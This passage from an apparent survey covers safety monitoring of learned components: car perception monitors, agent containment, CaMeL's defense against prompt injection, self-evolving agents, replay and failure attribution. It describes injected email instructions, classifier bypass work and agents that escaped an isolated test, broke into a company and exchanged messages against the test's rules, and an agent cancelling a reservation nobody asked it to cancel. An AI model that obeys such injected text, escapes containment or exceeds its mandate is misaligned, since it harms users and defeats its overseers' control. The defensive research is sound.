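Monitors that use the detector's output share some of its blind spots. A low confidence score can warn of a doubtful detection, but a missed object may have no box to score, as *TRIM* (2026) notes. Tracking objects over time helps only if the detector found the object earlier. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor raised an alarm when a nearby pedestrian vanished from the detector's output without leaving the area. It caught 29 of 31 failures in 100 difficult scenarios and gave no false alarms in 100 normal ones, although 100 scenarios are too few to rule out false alarms in up to about 3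 percent of normal scenarios.

A separate sensor avoids this problem. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a monitor that finds obstacles in lidar data by geometry, with no learned part. For an obstacle at distance x, the method guarantees detection if the obstacle's height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The guarantee therefore requires taller obstacles at greater distances, and this sets the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the network misses an obstacle that the monitor finds, the monitor brakes.

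Bansal and colleagues also worked out that such a monitor must not use any of the car's learned outputs that feed into the detector it checks. Suppose a fault in a program that cleans up sensor data makes the detector miss an obstacle. A monitor that doesn't use that program still finds the obstacle. If the monitor does use it, the error reaches the planner with probability f₁f₃, where f₁ is the probability that the detector's error reaches the planner when nothing stops it, and f₃ is the probability that the fault also corrupts the monitor. With f₁ = 0.5 and f₃ = 0.2, one such failure in ten reaches the planner.

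Bansal and colleagues do allow the monitor to use a network that finds lane markings, because the obstacle detector does not depend on it. The monitor can then ignore obstacles well outside the car's lane. The guarantee still holds when only the obstacle detector fails. But their definition of independence requires only that neither function feeds into the other. Both can use the same sensors, so glare could make the car miss an obstacle and misplace the lane at the same time. The monitor might then treat an obstacle straight ahead as one in the next lane. They exclude such double failures from the guarantee.

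### Retesting, penalties and different sensors

Developers can address changing coverage directly by retesting the network and the monitor together after every update. Terrosi and colleagues recommend this but acknowledge that it is much more onerous than testing them separately. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes suitable measures of how much safety the monitor adds to the particular network, how much danger remains, and how much useful operation the monitor prevents. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) argues that a monitor should predict violations of the whole system's safety requirements early enough to prevent them, whereas most existing methods look for the network's mistakes.

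In the example at the start of this section, the new network creates one hazard per 100,000 km, so collecting 300 of them to measure coverage takes 30 million km, the same distance as testing the accident rate directly. The better the network, the longer this takes. Simulation can speed this up if the simulator produces the same mix of hazards as real roads, but with online learning there is no time even for simulation.

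The monitor's own records are an unreliable shortcut. In the three-version example, the monitor resolves 83 hazards per million km with version 1 and 31 with version 3. Someone who counted only its interventions would conclude that the car had become much safer, although accidents had increased. (With a human supervisor, loss of practice could reduce coverage further.)

Penalising interventions during training takes little effort, and Hamilton and colleagues' results support it as a way to reduce dependence on a filter. However, it may also reduce the monitor's coverage, because the network learns to avoid the hazards that the monitor detects but not those it misses. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training on the monitor's alerts would make coverage fall further, which still seems to be an open question. Until someone tests this, engineers who use such a penalty should also penalise crashes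 and near misses that the monitor did not detect. They can do this in a simulator because it records every object's true position.

Giving the monitor and the network different sensors reduces shared faults, but it did not prevent the fall in coverage in CARLA, where the monitor already used lidar and the network used cameras. It also has a drawback, because the lidar monitor that Bansal and colleagues started from brakes for obstacles anywhere in its field of view, even when the network is working correctly, and can respond only with a full stop.

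Combining different kinds of monitor can catch more failures. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes tests on robots in which one detector flagged erratic movements and another flagged steady movements that were not achieving the task. Together they found 18 percent more failures than either did alone. However, each extra monitor can add false alarms, and a more sensitive threshold catches more failures but also causes more needless stops.

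Engineers can still use the simple multiplication if they can prove a minimum coverage for every kind of hazard. In the three-version example the minimum is 20 percent, so the accident rate cannot exceed 80 percent of the hazard rate, however the network changes. This bound is valid but weak, since it allows 40 accidents per million km for version 3, which has 19. The lidar monitor is guaranteed to cover all missed obstacles that are stationary and tall enough, as long as the sensors work and the car keeps to its speed limit. The guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, but not for crossing traffic, so it would not have prevented the extra accidents with version 3.

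## Language models as components of larger software systems

A language model is a neural network trained to continue a text. Its output is a string of words, and the effect of those words depends on the software that receives them, so limits on distance, speed or acceleration cannot contain the model.

### From text to action

A chat program only displays the words. To build an *agent*, such as Cursor's Composer, developers put the model inside a program that repeats three steps:

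1. The program assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model receives. It includes the developers' instructions, the user's request, notes from earlier tasks and descriptions of the available *tools*, such as a search engine or an email account.
2. The model produces more text. If that text contains a tool request in the agreed format, the program checks whether the agent has permission to use the tool, then runs it.
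3. The program adds the tool's result to the context and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces an answer without a tool request.

The model itself cannot open a file or send a message. The program does that, with whatever passwords and permissions people have given it.

Suppose a user asks a model how to free disk space, and it answers with a command that deletes the wrong folder. In a chat, the user may notice the mistake before copying the command, but an agent's program may run it immediately. Gopinath (2026) similarly argues in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that harmless advice becomes consequential once it directly starts a payment or changes a database.

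Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount a case from Australian news reports. A user who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked an agent whether it could move him up. The gym's booking service did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and the agent cancelled the one at the front of the list, which the user had not asked it to do. He told the agent to restore the reservation, but it could not. The same model could not have cancelled anything in a chat without access to the booking service.

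Tools also let strangers' text into the model's context. An email or web page may contain *prompt injection*, text written to make a model follow someone else's instructions. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the model receives the user's instructions and the stranger's text as one stream, and that nobody knows a reliable way to make it obey one part and treat the other purely as data.

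### Limiting what an agent can do

Developers can limit the harm from a bad output without making the model more reliable, for example by restricting the output's form. Willison describes a design in which a separate agent reads each file and can answer only yes or no when asked whether the file is relevant. Hidden text in a file can cause a wrong answer, but it cannot add a new action.

Under the principle of *least privilege*, permissions restrict an agent's tools to the access its task needs, so an agent that schedules meetings can use a calendar but not a bank account. *Bounded Agents* (2026) enforces such limits outside the model. It tests them by inserting the attacker's tool request directly, as if the model had already been fooled, so the result depends mainly on the limits rather than on the model's resistance to attack. The limits reduced the task completion rate by 8.6 percentage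 points.

A *sandbox* restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. Willison (2026) quotes an argument for sandboxes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The argument is that if passwords never enter the sandbox, no user, attacker or model can steal them from it.

These limits apply to all text, whereas a *classifier* is a separate model that judges whether a particular text is dangerous. It can miss dangerous text or flag harmless text. *CT0* (2026) reports a small test with two fixed attacks. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded in 16 of 64 attempts, and the agent completed 23 of 32 harmless tasks. One classifier cut the successful attacks to 4 but also cut the completed tasks to 13. With another, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. A fixed text-matching rule stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 18 of the 64 tasks under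 attack, compared with 42 without a guard.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

A system can also pass a risky request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests that the classifiers flagged. This happened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

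Anthropic also gave selected organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. The public and restricted products therefore differ in the system around the model. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal way past the classifiers in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every such method, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly.

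The rules have since become more detailed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Opus 5 now takes over for biology, chemistry and some work on developing advanced AI, while Opus 4.8 still handles offensive cybersecurity. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning instead of passing them to another model. The classifiers also check memories, files and search results, so a document can trigger a switch even when the user's own message would not.

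Routing makes a system harder to audit, because an answer may come from a different model than the one the user chose. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic made its safeguard for AI development requests visible only after researchers complained. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent evaluations in which the system refused some prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8, with a fallback rate of 100 percent on one benchmark. Such scores measure the routed system and can be a poor guide to what Fable 5 would do without the classifiers.

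### One email through CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) defends against prompt injection by keeping all outside text away from the model that plans the agent's actions, rather than by trying to recognise malicious text. Willison illustrates it with a user who asks an agent to look up Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of a meeting the next day.

1. A *privileged* model receives the request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.
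2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the email. It has to return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a written policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the message goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

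Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger. The program has no step that forwards the inbox, and nothing in the email can add one. The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison's earlier design, which also used two models, had no protection against this, but in CaMeL the tag on the address triggers the check in step 4.

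CaMeL guarantees that the agent's actions stay within a program written from trusted information, and that every tool request meets the policies. Like the guarantee of a Simplex design, this holds whatever the untrusted component outputs. The guarantee depends on a correct interpreter and suitable policies. It does not ensure that the privileged model writes a sensible program or that the quarantined model's summaries are accurate. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users who receive too many approval requests may start accepting all of them.

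If the program has to choose between two actions, untrusted data can still influence the choice. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found this to be a serious weakness for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 in CaMeL's original setting, because the planner had to prepare for whatever might appear on the screen. A misleading page could lead the agent into the wrong branch. Policies help less here because the same click might log in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

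*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds to CaMeL a check on the whole program before it starts. CaMeL alone applies its policies only when the program reaches the relevant step, possibly after hours of work. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT translates the program into a finite set of states and searches every path for one that skips the approval. If it finds one, the planner uses that path to try to repair the program. The method resembles a shield for logical rules, and it can reject safe programs because it simplifies loops.

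### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's planner has to write the program before any data arrive, so it cannot examine an unexpected result and revise the program. This makes some requests impossible, such as "do everything on the list in this email", because the necessary steps are in untrusted text.

*SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, the paper's own design, completed 59 and let a few attacks through. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies switched on. A competing design completed about twice as many by letting programmers accept particular untrusted values at chosen points, though each exception might let an attack through.

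More capable models seem to lose less performance when CaMeL is added. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on 112 professional tasks. Using CaMeL in every agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests used no security policies, so these figures measure only the effect of separating instructions from data. Adding policies could reduce task completion further.

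Other designs lose less performance in ordinary use. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, *Kairos* (2026) cut the attack success rate from 37.8 to 1.7 percent by enforcing security at the system's boundary. The completion rate for harmless tasks fell only from 53.3 to 51.7 percent, but completion under attack fell from 55.5 to 37.1 percent.

CaMeL's benefit is becoming harder to measure because newer models resist the standard attacks on their own. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against GPT-4.1 and never in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. They caution that these were the benchmark's own attacks, and that attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model tested. A design like CaMeL is worth its drawbacks mainly where such attackers are likely and a single successful attack would do serious harm.

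### Secure agents in an insecure team

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee for single agents does not extend to a team of agents. In their example, a coordinating agent gets information about job applicants from a database agent, then tells a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. Each agent runs CaMeL. The coordinator correctly treats the summary as untrusted data, but includes it in its message to the third agent. The third agent treats that message as a request from its user, so its planner reads all of it as trusted instructions. In a test with planted text in the database, the third agent also sent the summary to an outsider.

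Every agent followed its own rules, and the failure arose where one passed text to another. The system needs to be checked as a whole, as with the collision-avoidance networks, which could give acceptable advice at each step and still steer an aircraft into a collision.

The remedy is to give agents separate channels for instructions and data, and to have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. The channels lowered the completion rate for professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than 1 point for the two strongest models.

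### How an agent changes while its weights stay frozen

Cursor's retraining loop changes Composer's weights. An agent can also change while its model's weights stay fixed, because the program around the model may save notes about past tasks, create new tools or rewrite the instructions that organise the work. These affect the agent's behaviour by changing the model's context or the available actions. As with online learning, the changes take effect without a release step.

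*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls harmful changes of this kind *misevolution*. In one experiment, a coding agent saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming problems. In another, a program searched for the arrangement of model calls that solved the most coding problems. The researchers then asked both agents for harmful code.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After adding a warning |
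|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4 percent | 54.4 percent | 66.9 percent |
| Memory | Harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6 percent | 20.6 percent | 13.1 percent |
| Arrangement of model calls | Requests refused | 36.3 percent | 5.6 percent | 13.1 percent |
| Arrangement of model calls | Harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4 percent | 83.1 percent | 77.5 percent |

The second agent generated three answers and combined them. The combining step favoured detailed answers, which do more harm when the request is harmful. Warning this agent to consider safety when combining answers helped somewhat, as did warning the first agent to treat its memories only as references.

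A single event can change how an agent behaves. In a simulated customer service job, an agent's behaviour was stable for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and saved the experience. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Agents also built tools for one task and reused them in more sensitive ones, with unsafe results in 65.5 percent of cases on average.

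Harmless experience can also make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents based on seven models save notes only from benign tasks. All seven then carried out more harmful requests on each of three benchmarks. With GPT-4o, the rate on one web benchmark rose from 37 to 51 percent. Lengthening the prompt by the same amount without the notes gave 38 percent, so the notes' content was responsible, not their length. The notes described how to complete tasks but not when to refuse. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm but made the agents refuse more harmless requests.

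Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, examined whether a malicious request can lead an agent to cause harm during later, harmless tasks. Their agents saved successful procedures as reusable "skills". For example, a user might have an agent send private settings to an outside address and save this as the standard setup. If someone much later asks only for the standard setup, the agent sends the settings again. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods on sequences that mixed malicious and harmless tasks. They then deleted everything except the saved skills and gave each agent three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session.

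Checking skills when the agent saved and retrieved them cut the share of tasks that caused harm in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 percent. Nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were malicious, and every agent used the same underlying model, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. They do show that testing a frozen model before release is a poor guide to how an agent behaves once it has filled its memory. Saved notes and skills are readable text, so developers can inspect a skill, delete it or restore an earlier library. This is an advantage over online learning, where nobody can easily find the harmful part of a changed set of weights.

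### Can a system contain a model that nobody fully understands?

The case for containment is that it does not require an understanding of the model. A program that cannot reach a bank account cannot empty it, whatever the model outputs. Gopinath develops this idea mathematically, treating alignment as a property of the whole system. Let L_system be the set of all sequences of events the system can produce. Designers specify L_max, the sequences they permit, and L_min, the ones the system must be able to produce. They then have to show that

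L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max

In the email example, L_max might exclude every sequence in which a message goes to an unapproved address, while L_min contains one in which the reminder reaches Bob. Both limits matter, as CaMeL's lost tasks show, because an agent that refused everything would meet the upper limit but fail the lower one.

In Gopinath's construction, each component agrees only to changes that obey its own rules, and a controller above the components checks the rules for their joint effect. A change takes place only if all the checks succeed. The team of CaMeL agents lacked this joint check. Gopinath proves, with a computer-checked version of the proof, that if every part and every connecting check meets its obligations, the whole system stays within its specification. The theorem covers only the properties that people have written down, and it applies only if the running software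 matches the mathematical description. Gopinath leaves verifying that match to future work.

Critics of relying on containment doubt that either condition can hold for open-ended tasks. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that traditional safety cases depend on clear system boundaries and known failure modes. Developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it, and an outside supplier may change the model in ways the system owner cannot control.

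Lu and Bengio add evidence that agents find gaps in the restrictions placed on them. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that agents in a cybersecurity test had exploited a previously unknown flaw in their isolated environment, reached the public internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although the test required them to work separately. In tests that Anthropic disclosed, a configuration error left the machines connected to the internet, and agents gained access to three real organisations. One older model continued after concluding that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped.

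These incidents support the critics to different degrees. The gym's booking service lacked an ordinary permission check, and Anthropic's error was a wrong setting. Better engineering would have prevented both problems, so neither is evidence that containment is impossible. The OpenAI case is stronger evidence, because nobody could have written a rule about an unknown flaw. A proof about that environment would also have failed, unless its description of the software had included the flaw. However, these were hacking tests, in which the agents' task was to find weaknesses.

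Lu and Bengio still want containment, with permissions, independent checks and human approval, as well as a supervisory model that estimates the likely consequences of an action before the agent takes it. The supervisory model's training would reward the accuracy of its predictions but not their effects, to avoid giving it an incentive to manipulate people. Such a model might have flagged the cancelled gym reservation without a rule about gyms. But it would also be a learned component, so nobody would know in advance which cases it covers, and Lu and Bengio do not test the proposal.

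The two proposals are therefore compatible, and much of the disagreement depends on the task. Containment works best when designers can define the harm as a condition on an action, such as a payment above a limit or a message to an unknown address. It works less well when the harm depends on what the output means, as with misleading advice or a subtle bug in a program.

Stronger models make strict containment designs more practical because they lose fewer tasks to CaMeL's restrictions. But they are also better at finding gaps in containment, and people give them more access. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, access they would have refused a year earlier.

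## Records, tracing and human supervision

If an agent with that much access takes down a service, its developers will want to know which part of the system was responsible and whether anyone could have stopped it. Finding the responsible part depends on what the system recorded, but good records do little to help a supervisor notice a mistake in time to stop it.

### What a replay needs

An auditor can investigate a decision by trying a *replay*, which means running the system again under the same conditions and checking whether it does the same thing. For a frozen photo sorter that works alone, the auditor usually needs only the photograph, the weights and the program that runs them. If a car brakes hard on an empty road, its engineers would need much more to replay the decision.

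| Record | Why the engineers need it |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The tracker and planner depend on several seconds of sensor data with exact times, not on one picture |
| Exact weights | A detector from the week before may give the same object a different score |
| Software versions and settings | A changed threshold can remove a box, and a different processor can round a score of 0.5001 down to 0.4999 |
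| Random seeds | Programs that use random numbers repeat their results only from the same starting point |
| Intermediate outputs | Boxes, tracks and predicted paths show where the replay first departs from the original |
| Interventions | If a monitor or a driver braked, the later pictures depend on that and not on the network's command |

A log that satisfies a legal duty may still lack some of these items.

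Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested how well replay works for a language-model agent. They reran the agent's recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, without the language model. With the declared random seed and time limit, 42 runs matched the originals in printed text, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched.

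Most of the mismatches were minor. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed to match the first time, the replay's earliest difference was in text about when a login token expired, and at least 24 of those runs still ended with the right database changes and test results. But an auditor can't ignore such differences, because a live agent might have reacted to the changed text.

A replay can also pass every check and still be incomplete. In one case, two replays matched the original run and had identical databases, but their random number generators had reached different positions. When Liu and Lu sent the same password-reset request in both, the replies were the same, but the apps stored different reset codes. The replays also differed in their login tokens. In one, the last login had produced the same token as the first, so logging out disabled both logins. In the other, the first token still worked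 after logout. These tests cover one agent in an old version of one simulator, but hidden state of this kind is common in ordinary software.

### Which version made the decision?

Continual learning makes it harder to supply the exact weights. If Cursor released a Composer checkpoint every five hours, the fastest rate Jackson and colleagues describe, it would produce 24 × 365 / 5 = 1,752 versions a year. If each took up 200 gigabytes, a year's checkpoints would fill about 350 terabytes. A company can afford to store that much, but it also has to record which checkpoint produced each answer, because two users who make the same request on the same day may get different versions, and an agent may change versions during a long task.

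An auditor with the right checkpoint can repeat a decision but may not be able to explain why the model learned to make it. Explaining that would also require the user interactions and rewards from the last round of training. Those interactions were with the previous checkpoint, so the auditor may have to trace the cause back through many versions.

A network that learns online has no discrete versions unless the system logs its weights. NASA's engineers could trace the F-15's roll oscillations because they had recorded the network's few weights in flight. Logging every update to a network with 100 million weights, at four bytes per weight and ten updates a second, would produce 4 gigabytes of data a second. Engineers could instead save the weights once a minute, log everything the network learned from in between, and recompute the updates. This works only if the computer repeats every calculation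 exactly, because small rounding differences can grow in a closed loop.

For an agent that saves notes and skills, the log also has to include the agent's memory at the time of a failure, because the current memory may no longer contain the note that caused the failure.

### Do separate modules make a car easier to audit?

In a strictly modular car, the planner receives a list of objects and nothing else from the cameras. Engineers can therefore test how detecting a pedestrian affected a decision by deleting the pedestrian from the list, running the planner again and checking whether the plan changes. If the list was wrong, the fault came before the planner, but if the list was right and the plan was bad, the fault was in the planner.

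Tesla replaced this modular design with one large network that takes in camera video and other sensor data and produces the next steering and acceleration commands. In a talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said the modular design was "so much easier to debug", but that it was too hard to write rules for human preferences, such as when to cross into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. The interface between perception and planning also lost information, including how uncertain a detection was, as happens when a threshold discards a pedestrian with a score of 0.48.

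Tesla's engineers can still prompt the network to output objects, traffic lights, road edges or an explanation in plain language. But Elluswamy described these outputs as auxiliary and said that only the control actions matter in the car. The network could list a pedestrian correctly and still steer too close, because the steering does not have to depend on the list. Similarly, the plain-language explanation may be plausible and even correct, but an auditor cannot assume that it describes the calculation that determined the steering.

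Tesla also reruns old failures on new networks. In one example, an older network had driven rather close to a pedestrian, and a newer one moved over earlier. A separate network generates the video for these tests, so the tests are better evidence about the new version than about the old decision.

Waymo's design is more like its rivals' than their public arguments suggest. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy says that training adjusts Tesla's whole network, from controls back to sensor inputs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training that also passes through its whole model. However, Waymo's model identifies objects and road features explicitly as an intermediate step, and a separate onboard layer checks each planned path. Engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether the perception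 part found it all, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out.

The parts of Waymo's model also exchange *embeddings*, long lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. Deleting a pedestrian from the object list would not delete the pedestrian from the embeddings. So an auditor who finds that the object list is correct can rule out one kind of fault, but cannot tell how much the plan depended on that list.

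Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that "you can't build trust with a black box" and calls a separate validation layer non-negotiable. This layer checks driving plans against physical limits and traffic laws, so a record of the plans it rejected would help an auditor. But the layer is also based on AI, so when it accepts a dangerous plan, engineers have to explain two learned components instead of one.

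Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president says pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants would favour the company because of its head start. Neither company's account includes figures on how often its engineers trace a failure to the right cause, so the case for modules rests on the reasoning above and on Elluswamy's admission about debugging.

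### Which agent failed, and at which step?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* that failures in teams of language-model agents are hard to trace, even though the agents are separate and exchange readable text. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems and had three experts label the agent and the step responsible. They defined the responsible step as the earliest one at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. The experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of them.

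Zhang and colleagues then had language models do the same job in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until they found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for finding the agent that made the mistake, with an average accuracy of 53.5 percent. Reading step by step was best for finding the step, but it was right only 14.2 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for random guesses. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods was close to zero.

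The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. In one five-agent system, each method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. A developer could use that to decide which agent to improve, but not to determine what went wrong in a particular case.

Accuracy has since improved. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues present DuoTrace, which learns what successful runs look like and selects the most unusual 20 percent of steps, with their immediate context, for a language model to examine. The best combination correctly identified the agent in 72.3 percent of the same 184 failures and the step in 50.0 percent. Newer models account for part of the gain, and step accuracy on the longer logs was still only 31 percent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent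 Systems* (2026) also found much lower accuracy for steps than for agents with every method it compared.

Better records help too. The 2025 collection contains what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that a developer could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone in at least 21 percent of that collection's cases. They built a new collection of 220 failures with full inputs, tool logs, agent settings and system designs. With these records, their main method found the right agent in 66 percent of cases and the right step in 30 percent. Without the inputs, settings and designs, those rates were 54 and 17 percent. Letting the method rerun the system from a suspect step raised its accuracy in finding the right step by another 3 percentage points.

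The answer also depends on the definition of responsibility. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 3, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through at step 5. Under the 2025 definition, the cause is step 3, because correcting it would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues would blame step 5, where the system lost its chance to recover. This question doesn't arise with a standalone model, because it is the only part that could have failed. In a system, engineers need to agree on which part is supposed to catch which errors before they can assign responsibility.

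### Testing a diagnosis by repairing the failure

Replay offers a test that does not depend on anyone's labels. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), Canale and Soulis restored a simulated shop's back office to its exact state before a chosen step, replaced one action of the agent, and let the same agent continue. They scored each diagnosis as

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the agent's own action

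and ran five continuations of each. The subtraction matters because agents behave differently each time. When the researchers restarted runs at a random step without changing anything, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) deals with the same randomness by resampling a step and measuring how the range of outcomes shifts.

In one failed run, an agent sent a customer an incomplete email about refunds for late deliveries. Of the 13 models that diagnosed the failure, seven replaced the email with one that led to success in all five continuations. The original email led to success in only one of five, so these models scored 80 points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier and scored −60, because the run could still have succeeded from that point but failed every time after the change.

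The best model averaged 51.3 points over 62 failures, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. How often a model agreed with the others about where a mistake occurred only weakly predicted how well it repaired the mistake. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the majority most often but ranked eighth for repairs.

Canale and Soulis also had models supervise runs live. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or, once per run, replace the action. It didn't know whether the run would fail. Four models both repaired runs afterwards and supervised them live, on the same 62 failures. Three did about equally well at both, but GPT-6.1 Sol's repair score was 45.2 points afterwards and only 30.6 live. It often intervened early to make the agent read another document, after which the agent could still make its original mistake. One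 model out of four is weak evidence for a general gap, but it is a reason to test live supervision separately.

Companies use AI supervisors partly because people cannot review everything. Waymo's "Critic" searches millions of miles of driving each week for bad behaviour, so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. Waymo warns that without a good critic, its driver risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo said in 2025 that the driver, the critic and the simulator all derive from the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots.

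### Why people miss the mistakes of a reliable system

Human supervisors have a different problem, which is that serious mistakes can be rare. Suppose an agent makes one in 1,000 actions, and a supervisor approves 100 actions every working day. A mistake comes up about once every two weeks, and someone who approved everything unread would be right 99.9 percent of the time. If developers make the agent ten times more reliable, the supervisor meets a mistake about once every 20 weeks. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

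A person supervising a vehicle also has little time to intervene, whereas someone reading a standalone model's answer can think before acting on it. A car at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres if the supervisor takes two seconds to notice a problem and react. The operator in Tempe looked up only about a second before the crash.

More time does not solve the problem, because people also accept wrong suggestions when the evidence is in front of them, a tendency called *automation bias*. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

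| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderate | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

The AI was simulated, and clinics would not keep using a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases for long. Radiologists might trust an AI even more if its errors were rarer, but the experiment could not test this. The table also compares readings made with right suggestions to those made with wrong ones, not to readings made without AI, so part of the difference may come from right suggestions helping the radiologists.

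*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who each assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 23 percent of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63 percent without the AI. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60 to 47 percent with the AI, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63 percent. Each figure comes from only 30 readings. Experience protected people in both experiments, but the results differ on whether it can protect them completely.

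### Do supervisors lose their skills?

If experience protects against automation bias, a system that erodes experience would weaken its own supervision. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined this in colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, some before and some after their four Polish centres began using it for some patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

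This was an observational study, so the AI may not be the cause. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and once AI was available, doctors may have used it for particular kinds of patients.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

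| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| 6 experienced | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

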